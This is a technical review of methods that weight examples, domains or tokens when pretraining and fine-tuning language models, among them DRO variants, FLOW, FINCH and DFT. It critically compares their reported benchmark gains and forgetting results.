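The two larger models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, use the Llama architecture and were trained on random samples of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The smaller was trained on about 100 billion tokens and the larger on about 175 billion. LinUpper raised the average score over 19 benchmarks from 46.56 to 47.55 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 49.79 to 51.14 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores improved on 11 benchmarks for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Sow and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more.

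That conclusion depends on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. LinUpper lowered the SST-2 score by 7.45 points at 1.4 billion parameters and raised it by 19.50 at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter ERM model scored 49.89%, no better than chance and well below the smaller ERM model's 66.86%. A slight preference for one of the two answers can greatly change a pretrained model's score on this kind of test, so the 19.50-point gain is probably weak evidence of how well either model understands reviews.

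| Tasks included | Gain at 1.4 billion | Gain at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| All except SST-2 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Ten more informative tasks | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same ten without BoolQ | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The ten tasks in the third row leave out SST-2, six others on which the ERM models scored close to chance, and two 100-question versions of tests already on the list. On these ten tasks, the gain is about half a point at both sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, most of it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ERM model scored 61.59% and answering "yes" every time would score about 62%. The larger model improved on eight of the ten tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but whether the gain grows with size depends on which tasks are included.

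Sow and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the half-point difference may be due to chance. They also report no held-out perplexity for these two models, which would have been a less noisy measure. The larger model had a higher temperature and fewer tokens per parameter (25 against about 70), which further complicates the comparison between sizes. In the small models, LinUpper at r = 1 already performed much like ERM. The 7-billion-parameter run used still milder weights, so one would expect a small effect.

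The experiments show that loss-based weighting is practical at 7 billion parameters, as the earlier overhead estimate suggested, but they give only weak evidence that it improves the model.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

A single weight for a whole text averages over its easy and hard words. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, can weight each token separately. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token and k sets the strength. Since p is exp(−loss), tokens with higher loss get more weight, but the weight never exceeds 1.

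In *MiLe Loss*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that a low p doesn't always mean the model has something to learn. After "I like playing", a good model might give "basketball" a probability of only 0.18 because several other sports are just as likely. *MiLe Loss* replaces focal loss's factor with (1 + H)^k, where H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are.

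Suppose k = 1 and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.18. If it spreads the rest evenly over four other sports, H is 1.6 and the weight is 2.6. If it spreads the rest evenly over a thousand words, the weight is 7.1. Focal loss gives both cases a weight of 0.82.

Entropy is also the model's expected loss if its probabilities are right. At k = 1, MiLe's weight is therefore the chi-squared DRO weight with a constant of 1, but with the expected loss in place of the actual loss. The two weights differ most when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives 95% to one wrong word and 1% to each of five others, including the correct one, the loss is 4.6 but the MiLe weight is only 1.3. This should help with typing errors and other random mistakes. It doesn't help with text that is noisy throughout, which Su and colleagues acknowledge has high entropy and could receive too much weight.

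Computing the entropy takes a few operations per vocabulary entry, perhaps a hundred thousand per token, while training a 6.7-billion-parameter model takes about 40 billion per token. But the entropy calculation needs the full set of output probabilities, which some fused loss kernels never store.

Su and colleagues set k = 1 and pretrained models of three sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text from 22 sources. The table shows accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks, averaged over tests with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt.

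| Parameters | Training tokens | ERM | Focal loss | MiLe Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 100 billion | 48.4 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 51.8 | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 100 billion | 58.0 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 200 billion | 61.0 | – | 61.9 |

Focal loss, which weights by the actual loss, helped the two smaller models and slightly hurt the largest. Its gain at 1.2 billion parameters is doubtful because BoolQ accounts for about nine tenths of it. With five examples in the prompt, that model scored 62.17% on BoolQ, the same score it would get by answering "yes" to every question.

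MiLe Loss did better than ERM at every model size, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. At 6.7 billion parameters and with five examples, it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 58.2% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and from 26.3% to 28.8% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Guessing hardly helps on either test, so these gains are more convincing than LinUpper's gain on SST-2.

Su and colleagues say that the advantage grows with more training, but their results are mixed. Between 100 and 200 billion tokens, the gain rose from 0.4 to 1.0 points with no examples and from 1.0 to 1.3 with five, but fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with one. The results show no sign that the advantage disappears quickly, as it might if the weights only sped up early learning.

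The benchmark gains came with slightly worse text prediction on average. Perplexity on held-out Pile text was 5.473 for ERM, 5.467 at k = 0.5, 5.492 at k = 1 and 6.317 at k = 5. At k = 1, the model predicted rare tokens noticeably better and common ones very slightly worse. Perplexity rose because common tokens make up 80% of the text. Rare tokens include many names and technical terms, which may be why the trivia scores improved.

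### Weights from influence and similarity

Some pretraining methods weight texts by a measure other than loss. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) scores each text by how strongly training on it would affect the model's prediction of that same text. Texts with large gradients tend to score high. The method favours high-scoring texts early in training, then changes the sign of the temperature to favour low-scoring ones, on the grounds that a high score in a well-trained model often indicates noise. LinUpper instead starts with nearly equal weights and later puts more emphasis on hard texts.

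*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (ICLR 2026) presents ADAPT, which weights training texts by similarity. According to *DataFlex* (2026), ADAPT compares a numerical representation of each text with those of a chosen validation set and gives more weight to the closest matches. The ADAPT paper reports better results than data selection, data mixing and earlier online methods for the same total compute, in both pretraining and instruction tuning. An equal-compute comparison is a stricter test than a claim of low overhead. But ADAPT favours texts that resemble the validation set, whether they are easy or hard, so its success doesn't support DRO.

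*DataFlex* also warns that scoring individual texts takes more compute as the model and dataset grow. This is a much smaller problem for losses than for influence scores, which need gradient information.

### Weights on whole domains

Pretraining data come from domains such as web pages, books and code, and a model's average loss on a domain is much less noisy than its loss on one text. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses group DRO to set the proportion of each domain in the training data. It trains a small reference model normally, then trains a second small model with more weight on the domains where its loss most exceeds the reference model's. DoReMi averages those weights over the second run and uses the result as the data mixture for a large model.

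Measuring the excess loss over a reference model avoids the problem with serial numbers, because text that neither model can predict gets no extra weight. Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to choose the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, and reported that average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's default proportions. This is far more than any gain from weighting individual texts. However, they used robust optimisation only on the small model, and trained the large one with ERM on a fixed mixture. Two runs at 280 million parameters take about 7% as much compute as one at 8 billion on the same number of tokens, so the method adds compute before the main run instead of within each step.

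The approach relies on good mixtures for small models also being good for large ones. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that data mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models. Text weights and domain weights can also work together. When Sow and colleagues added LinUpper to a DoReMi mixture in their 300-million-parameter model, the average score rose from 41.0 with DoReMi alone to 41.5. LinUpper with equal sampling scored 40.9.

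Sheared LLaMA, by Xia and colleagues (2023), adjusts the data mixture during the main run. The researchers pruned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 into smaller models and then continued pretraining them. Their dynamic batch loading regularly compares the loss on each domain with a target and multiplies the domain's share by an exponential of the excess loss, so later batches contain more text from domains that miss their targets. Because this changes how often texts are sampled, not how their losses are weighted, the model uses no compute on texts that would then receive little weight.

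Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, replaced the exponential rule with one derived from their theory of a single artificial neuron. A Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls the domain weights towards equal values, and each update extrapolates from the last two sets of weights. Extrapolating a handful of domain weights takes almost no memory, unlike the ALSO optimiser's extrapolation of gradients.

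Cao and colleagues continued the pretraining of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B for up to 92.4 million tokens, and the average over 11 tasks was 49.87, against 48.91 for the original rule. Most of this gain came from BoolQ, where the score was 7.25 points higher (63.64 against 56.39). Without BoolQ, the average gain falls from 0.96 to 0.34. The run was short, at about one token for every 14 parameters. The paper calls the experiment a "preliminary exploration", and it compares two robust rules but doesn't include ERM.

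LARE, a more recent method from *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), gives low-loss domains more weight instead of less. It makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its average loss, so it would upweight domains like code, on which LinUpper did worse than ERM. In a 30-billion-token test with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, LARE gave the lower-loss domain roughly two to three times the weight of the other. It did about as well as a fixed ratio of 1:2, without the extra runs needed to find that ratio.

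## Fine-tuning language models on hard or on easy examples

A model can lose existing abilities during fine-tuning, which is a reason to favour easy examples that doesn't apply to pretraining from scratch. Researchers have reported improvements from favouring either hard or easy examples. Favouring harder examples raised average benchmark scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points over equal weights. Favouring easier ones usually preserved more of the model's general abilities, with somewhat worse performance on the new task, but a lower learning rate may explain part of the benefit to general abilities.

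### A hundred more batches, weighted towards hard texts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Take the Bull by the Horns*, tried to improve already trained language models by briefly training them further on ordinary text. They first ranked texts from C4, a collection of web pages, by the loss of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The text with the highest loss was a list of academic references, which no model could predict word for word. They present the text ranked 5,000th, an explanation of psychology, as more informative. But the passage they print reads like automatically reworded filler, so a moderate loss doesn't guarantee quality either.

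MidRanking skips the two hardest texts in each batch of eight and trains on the next two. On OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, it averaged 43.99 on six benchmarks. The average was 43.87 for training on all eight texts, 43.86 for the two hardest and 43.72 for the two easiest.

The paper's main method, IR-DRO (instance-reweighted DRO), weights the texts in a batch instead of selecting some of them. The weights solve the KL-DRO problem with a fixed penalty, so a text with loss ℓᵢ gets the weight exp(ℓᵢ/r) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch, where r is the temperature. IR-DRO does not clip the weights, and it gives the largest ones to the hardest texts, which MidRanking skips because they are probably noise.

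How much more a high-loss text weighs depends on whether its loss is averaged or summed over its tokens. Chen and colleagues set r to 10, which is a sharpness of 0.1. The reference list had a loss of 1.13 and the psychology text 0.54, so the list would weigh only 6% more. These losses look like averages per token, but the paper's formula sums the losses of all the tokens. If two 500-token texts had average losses 0.1 apart, their summed losses would differ by 50, and one text would weigh 148 times as much as the other.

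The weights probably didn't differ much between examples, because Chen and colleagues found that differentiating through them instead of holding them constant didn't affect the results. Differentiating barely changes the weights if each example's loss is averaged over its tokens, but it could easily multiply some of them by 5 or more if the loss is summed. However, the paper describes the weights as varying significantly within batches.

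The table gives average benchmark scores. The runs on C4 lasted 100 batches of eight texts each. On Alpaca and Open-Platypus, which are instruction datasets used to train pretrained models to answer requests, the weights applied throughout fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Before further training | Equal weights | IR-DRO | Gain over equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, C4 | 43.58 | 43.87 | 44.04 | 0.17 |
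| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, C4 | 51.20 | 51.68 | 51.79 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, C4 | 65.62 | 65.52 | 65.72 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Alpaca | – | 63.20 | 63.29 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Open-Platypus | – | 63.22 | 63.36 | 0.14 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 0.60 points, but they measure these relative to the model before further training. For Sheared-LLaMA, training with equal weights was enough to gain 0.48 of the 0.59 points. All five gains over equal weights are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they are very small and the paper reports no repeated runs. Almost half of the gain for LLaMA-2-7B on C4 comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

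In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Open-Platypus for three epochs. Continuing for 100 batches with IR-DRO raised the average from 63.22 to 63.68, but they didn't run the extra batches with equal weights, so the gain could come from the additional training. Training on only the easiest quarter of each batch raised the average to 63.57, while training on the hardest quarter lowered it to 62.92. The IR-DRO gain, the largest in instruction tuning, is therefore poor evidence for favouring hard examples.

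The method takes very little compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 texts of 2,048 tokens each takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to pretrain LLaMA-2-7B on two trillion tokens.

### Easy examples, with weights fixed in advance

FLOW (fine-tuning with pre-trained loss-oriented weighting) is meant to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. One remedy is to mix in some of the original pretraining data, but the developers of most large models don't release it. Sanyal and colleagues therefore try to keep the model close to its starting point by choosing which fine-tuning examples to emphasise.

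Let ℓᵢ be the pretrained model's loss on example i. They choose weights πᵢ that sum to one and minimise

Σ πᵢ ℓᵢ + τ Σ πᵢ log πᵢ.

The first term is smallest when all the weight is on the easiest example, and the second is smallest when the weights are equal. The same derivation as for KL-DRO, with the sign of the loss reversed, gives πᵢ proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/τ). FLOW uses this exponential without normalising it, which only rescales the total loss.

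Sanyal and colleagues set the temperature τ to the median loss in the fine-tuning dataset. An example with zero loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median loss has a weight of 0.14. For the four losses 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, the median is 0.75.

| Weighting | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 4 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
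| IR-DRO, r = 10 | 21.7% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 3.9 |
| FLOW, τ = 0.75 | 52.8% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.3% | 2.5 |

FLOW and IR-DRO thus differ in strength as well as direction. FLOW almost removes the hardest example, whereas IR-DRO changes the balance only slightly.

FLOW's single scoring pass adds a sixth to the compute of a two-epoch run, the length Sanyal and colleagues used. The same pass can be reused for any number of trial runs with different learning rates. Each weight is a stored number during training, so the processors don't have to exchange losses or wait for a whole batch.

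### Results on MetaMathQA

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on MetaMathQA, which contains 395,000 maths questions and answers that a language model produced from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and another collection. They tested the models on the new task with GSM8K's test questions, and measured forgetting with MMLU, MBPP (short Python programming problems) and six tests of common sense. The table also shows results for fine-tuning with an L2 penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters.

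| Model | Training | Learning rate | GSM8K | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | – | 24.49 | 49.59 | 28.40 |
| | ERM | 0.00001 | 63.38 | 45.59 | 16.80 |
| | L2 penalty | 0.000005 | 62.85 | 48.43 | 24.80 |
| | FLOW | 0.000005 | 62.55 | 49.31 | 26.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 26.01 | 54.34 | 38.00 |
| | ERM | 0.00002 | 66.95 | 45.29 | 17.80 |
| | L2 penalty | 0.00001 | 66.87 | 51.28 | 33.60 |
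| | FLOW | 0.00001 | 65.58 | 51.86 | 36.00 |

Compared with ERM, FLOW lowered GSM8K scores by 0.83 and 1.37 points. The standard error of one score on this test is about 1.3 points, so the two methods may work equally well on this task. The improvements in retention are much larger. On MBPP, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's score by more than half, while FLOW reduced it by two points. Each result comes from a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain gains of 10 and 18 points on a 500-problem test.

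The learning rate is a more serious concern. Sanyal and colleagues chose the rate with the best GSM8K score for each method, which gave ERM twice FLOW's rate. Smaller steps usually cause less forgetting, and the paper reports no ERM run at the lower rate. The L2 penalty, which used the same rate as FLOW, recovered 8.0 MBPP points for Gemma, compared with FLOW's 10.0, and 15.8 for Llama, compared with FLOW's 18.2.

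Adding FLOW to the L2 penalty gives a better idea of what the weights contribute. For Gemma, it raised MMLU from 48.43 to 49.38 and MBPP from 24.80 to 26.60, but lowered GSM8K from 62.85 to 62.02. The benefit of easy-example weights is probably real, but only one or two points in this comparison. Adding FLOW to low-rank adapters produced larger gains of 1.1 points on GSM8K, 3.4 on MMLU and 3.0 on MBPP.

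Sanyal and colleagues predict that DRO's weights would be "very conducive to forgetting", but they didn't test this. The ablation in their appendix compares FLOW's weights on whole texts with similar weights on single tokens. The single-token weights almost prevented the model from learning GSM8K. The ablation doesn't include weights that favor hard examples. Running FLOW with the sign of the exponent reversed and the same learning rate would test the prediction directly.

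FLOW also reduced forgetting in image classifiers, but it lowered their accuracy on the new tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on six smaller datasets cut its average accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining data, from 79.0% to 36.9%. With FLOW, it fell to 76.1%. Average accuracy on the new datasets was 86.3% with FLOW and 91.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gap was on Cars, where accuracy was 74.6% with FLOW and 89.9% without it. A smaller ResNet-18 kept 65.2% accuracy on ImageNet with FLOW and 19.6% without it, and averaged 83.9% on the new datasets with FLOW and 89.1% without it.

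### Forgetting as a measure of generalisation

Whether a model generalises well depends on which new data it is tested on. Suppose the best parameters lie at 0 on a line for the old tasks and at 1 for the new task, and the error on each is the squared distance from its best point. Fine-tuning moves the model from 0 towards 1. At 1, the new task's error is 0 and the old tasks' error is 1, for a total of 1. Halfway, each error is 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Training to 1 is therefore best if only the new task matters, but stopping halfway is best if the old and new tasks matter equally.

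Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear model of this kind and show that FLOW slows its movement towards the new solution. The examples that would move the model most are the ones the pretrained model gets most wrong, and FLOW gives these the smallest weights. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, τ is the median squared error and the weights are rescaled to average one, their formula implies that the model moves at about 19% of its speed under ERM. By the same reasoning, giving hard examples larger weights would speed it up, which fits the evidence from pretraining that such weights accelerate early learning.

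FLOW still reaches the new solution if training lasts long enough, because this linear model can fit every fine-tuning example. Sanyal and colleagues point out that, in the simplest case, FLOW does no more than averaging the old and new parameters. Stopping early would have the same effect. FLOW can do something different when the inputs are suitably correlated.

DRO's guarantee doesn't help with forgetting, because it covers only reweightings of the training data, which here contains maths questions and no Python problems. Giving easy examples more weight preserves programming ability by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model, and it doesn't require knowing which abilities are at risk.

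The results of Chen and colleagues are compatible with FLOW's. Their C4 runs used general web text and tested general abilities, so the model was learning much the same things it had to retain. There was also little forgetting to prevent, since 100 batches with equal weights lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average by only 0.1 points. In FLOW's experiments, thousands of steps on maths questions seriously damaged other abilities. Favouring hard examples can therefore help in broad training and do harm in narrow training, although neither paper compares it with favouring easy examples in both settings.

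Whether hard or easy examples are more useful may also depend on the amount of data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning on full datasets with fine-tuning after removing the longest or shortest 10% of examples, treating longer ones as harder. Removing hard examples helped when there was little data, and removing easy ones helped when there was a lot. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the variance argument for DRO, but length is only a rough substitute for loss, so this isn't a direct test.

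### Other tests of hard-example weights

No independent re-run of IR-DRO seems to have appeared. *DataFlex* did apply the hard-example weighting that Sow and colleagues used in pretraining to instruction tuning. It trained low-rank adapters on 100,000 examples from OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. The full-data and random-subset runs both weighted all examples equally.

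| Model | Full data | Random subset | Hard-example weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.4 | 39.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 69.5 | 72.2 |

The paper highlights the gain of 13.4 points over full-data training on Llama-3.2-3B, but training on a random subset, which is also ERM, gained 11.2 points. A random choice of examples shouldn't make that much difference, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in their learning-rate schedules. Sanyal and colleagues also measured 54.3% for the same model before fine-tuning, which is higher than every result in the table's first row. The test formats may differ, but scores this low could be partly due to trouble with the answer format.

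Hard-example weights gained 2.2, 3.6 and 2.7 points over random subsets, which are the better baseline. These gains are consistent, but they come from single runs in a set-up where two versions of ERM differed by 11 points. On other benchmarks, covering reasoning, science questions, mathematics and instruction following, the average gain over random subsets was only 0.1 points for both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and 1.6 points over three tests for Qwen3-14B.

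The reweighted run may also have been ERM, because each device processed one text at a time. Unless the software collected the losses from several devices before normalising, every weight would have been exactly one.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) provides stronger support for hard examples. The study added the same number of extra copies of hard, easy or random examples to a fine-tuning dataset, so all the runs used the same compute. Extra hard examples gave the best generalisation, and extra easy ones made performance worse. The researchers identified hard examples using losses recorded at 15 points in the training of a 70-million-parameter model, which worked better than using only the final losses. The history of a loss can help separate examples that a model learns slowly from those it never learns. IR-DRO and RGD can't make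 this distinction because they use only the current loss.

At a larger scale, the evidence is less favourable. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions about five cell lines. The full method, which combines extra weight for hard examples with a token weighting that takes neighbouring tokens into account, reached an accuracy of 0.696. With the same example weights but a simpler token weighting, accuracy was 0.528, below all four rival methods, which scored between 0.578 and 0.618. Emphasis on hard examples wasn't enough by itself, but the simpler token weighting could also be to blame for the low accuracy.

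### Re-runs of FLOW

Two groups have tested FLOW as a baseline for their own methods. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 19,000 maths answers written by a much larger model, and averaged the results over three runs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used biographies of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, so the task consists almost entirely of new information. The last two columns show the change in average score on general benchmarks from the original model.

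| Model and new task | Study | New task, ERM | New task, FLOW | General change, ERM | General change, FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | Diao and colleagues | 69.4 | 69.2 | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| GLM4-9B, maths | Diao and colleagues | 40.1 | 40.4 | −6.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | Diao and colleagues | 66.5 | 65.4 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | Prashant and colleagues | 83.5 | 77.5 | −9.6 | −8.0 |
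| Llama-3-8B, new facts | Prashant and colleagues | 83.3 | 76.0 | −9.0 | −12.2 |

FLOW also reduced forgetting in the maths experiments, but by less than Sanyal and colleagues found. It prevented about half of the forgetting in Qwen3-4B, a quarter in the 32-billion-parameter model and an eighth in GLM4-9B. (For Qwen3-4B under ERM, the paper reports a loss of 4.6 points, but its three benchmark scores imply 4.3.) The gain for Qwen3-4B comes entirely from CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, where the model scored 82.8 with FLOW and 74.5 without it. On the other two general tests, FLOW did slightly worse than ERM.

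FLOW clearly impaired the learning of new facts, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 24 points, compared with 30 for ERM. This is expected because a fact the model has never seen has a high loss, so FLOW gives it a low weight. Prashant and colleagues argue that the model has to learn exactly these examples. Much of MetaMathQA, by contrast, is familiar arithmetic in a consistent format, so a model can probably learn most of what it needs from the easier examples.

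FLOW also made forgetting worse in Llama-3-8B. The whole difference comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score fell by 36.9 points with FLOW and 21.7 with ERM. Without IFEval, the average drop would be 4.0 points with FLOW and 4.8 with ERM. Prashant and colleagues evaluated each method at the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the best accuracy on the new task. If the model learns the hard examples slowly with FLOW, that checkpoint may come later, after more training steps that can cause forgetting.

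### Slowing down on hard batches

Prashant and colleagues propose controlling forgetting through the learning rate instead of the example weights. Their argument has three steps:

1. A training step changes the parameters by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the network's derivatives are bounded, the log-probability of any old answer changes by at most a constant times η times the length of the gradient, plus a smaller second-order term.
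2. For cross-entropy, the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. A standard inequality limits that gap, and so the gradient's length, to a constant times the square root of the loss.
3. The forgetting in one step is therefore at most about a constant times η√loss.

Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, divides the learning rate by the square root of a moving average of the batch loss, up to a maximum rate. When the average loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Every example in a batch keeps the same weight, so hard examples still contribute fully. Their bound on forgetting could be far above the actual amount, and they don't claim that the schedule is optimal.

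FINCH matched ERM's accuracy on the new facts, reaching 83.3% with Qwen3-4B and 84.3% with Llama-3-8B. General scores rose by 0.1 points for Qwen3-4B and fell by 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B. A small learning rate without FINCH's adjustment also limited the general losses, to about 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8% and 69.5%, respectively.

Like FLOW, FINCH needs almost no extra compute per step, but it varies the emphasis over time instead of between examples. With plain gradient descent, RGD's unnormalised weights have the opposite effect to FINCH because they enlarge the steps while losses are high. If the bound is a good guide, that would increase forgetting at the start of fine-tuning, when the model has the most to forget.

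## Weighting tokens in supervised fine-tuning

Weights can also vary between tokens in the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model to reproduce example answers, and normally weights every token equally. Giving less weight to tokens the model assigns low probability has raised mathematics scores by far more than any weighting of whole texts, with almost no extra compute. But it worsens results in subjects where the pretrained model is very weak, and part of the gain probably comes from the model's output becoming less varied.

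### How hard each token pulls

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, raising its score slightly raises p at the rate p(1 − p). The log loss, −log p, falls at the rate 1/p as p rises. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 − p, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the correct token's score. This is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01, so even with equal weights, the gradient is about ten times as large for the unlikely token.

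*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which removes this emphasis by multiplying each token's loss by p and holding that weight constant during the backward pass. The pull becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the likely token and 0.0099 for the unlikely one, and is strongest at p = 0.5. The weight cancels the 1/p from differentiating the logarithm, so DFT in effect maximises the probability of each correct token instead of its logarithm.

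DFT weights each token by its probability p, which equals exp(−loss), so the weight is exponential in the loss with a sharpness of −1. This is KL-DRO with the sign reversed, applied to tokens and without a normaliser. The table compares it with weights that increase with loss.

| Token weighting | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.01 | Ratio, unlikely to likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.11 |
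| ERM | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| RGD, τ = 1 | 0.11 | 1.63 | 15 |
| Focal loss, k = 1 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 53 |
| Unclipped exponential, γ = 1 | 0.11 | 99 | 891 |

Wu and colleagues arrived at DFT through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from rewards. They rewrite the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning as an average over the model's own samples. In this form, a sample that matches the reference answer gets a reward of 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that answer, and any other sample gets zero. A match with a probability of 0.01 would get a reward of 100. They argue that such large rewards make training unstable and lead to overfitting, so DFT sets the reward for every match to one.

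The argument is weaker than it looks. The model would draw that sample only once in a hundred tries, so the large reward and the low probability cancel in the average. Fine-tuning doesn't sample at all, and the gradient on a token's logit never exceeds one in magnitude. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DFT helps.

### Large gains in mathematics

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems. They tested the models on five sets of problems, up to olympiad level, and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem.

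| Model | Before | ERM | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT needs no reference model and no additional pass through the network, because the forward pass already produces p. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DFT did better than ERM at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried, so a poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline doesn't seem to explain the gains. Trained with low-rank adapters, the same model scored 32.9 under DFT and 16.9 under ERM. On a cleaner dataset, from which an automatic checker had removed wrong solutions, the scores were 38.2 and 29.2. The smaller gain there would make sense if DFT works partly by ignoring bad tokens, though that run also lasted longer.

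Gains outside mathematics were smaller. After training on 10,000 general instructions, three Qwen models averaged 2.6 to 4.7 points more with DFT than with ERM on programming problems in eight languages. A 3-billion-parameter image–text model gained between 0.4 and 1.9 points on three tests of visual mathematics.

DFT reduced accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into a search engine, was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after ERM and 30.1% after DFT. Like FLOW, DFT gives the least weight to the facts that the model hasn't yet learned.

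### Strong and weak base models

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when this kind of weighting helps, using 8 base models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They compared objectives of the form (1 − p^α)/α. As α approaches zero, this becomes the log loss, and at α = 1 it has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on a token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p), so a larger α reduces the weight of unlikely tokens more.

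They measured how well a base model knows a domain by the average probability it assigns to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 in mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 in medicine, and close to zero for puzzles in which the model must read words drawn with keyboard characters. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B is strong in mathematics, even though it solved only 0.9% of the problems before fine-tuning.

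| Domain | Model | Average probability | Before | ERM | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | – | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
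| Medicine | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.5 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| Seven low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Seven low-resource languages | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

DFT clearly outperforms ERM in mathematics and code but does clearly worse in the languages and puzzles. Li and colleagues treat the two as equal in medicine, but DFT's score relative to ERM rises with the average probability across the four models, from a loss of 1.7 points at 0.50 to a gain of 0.3 at 0.59. Four models are too few to prove much, though their explanation predicts this pattern.

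On the puzzles, DFT made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Its score for how closely its answers resembled the correct words fell from 44.9 to 10.2 with DFT and rose to 82.5 with ERM.

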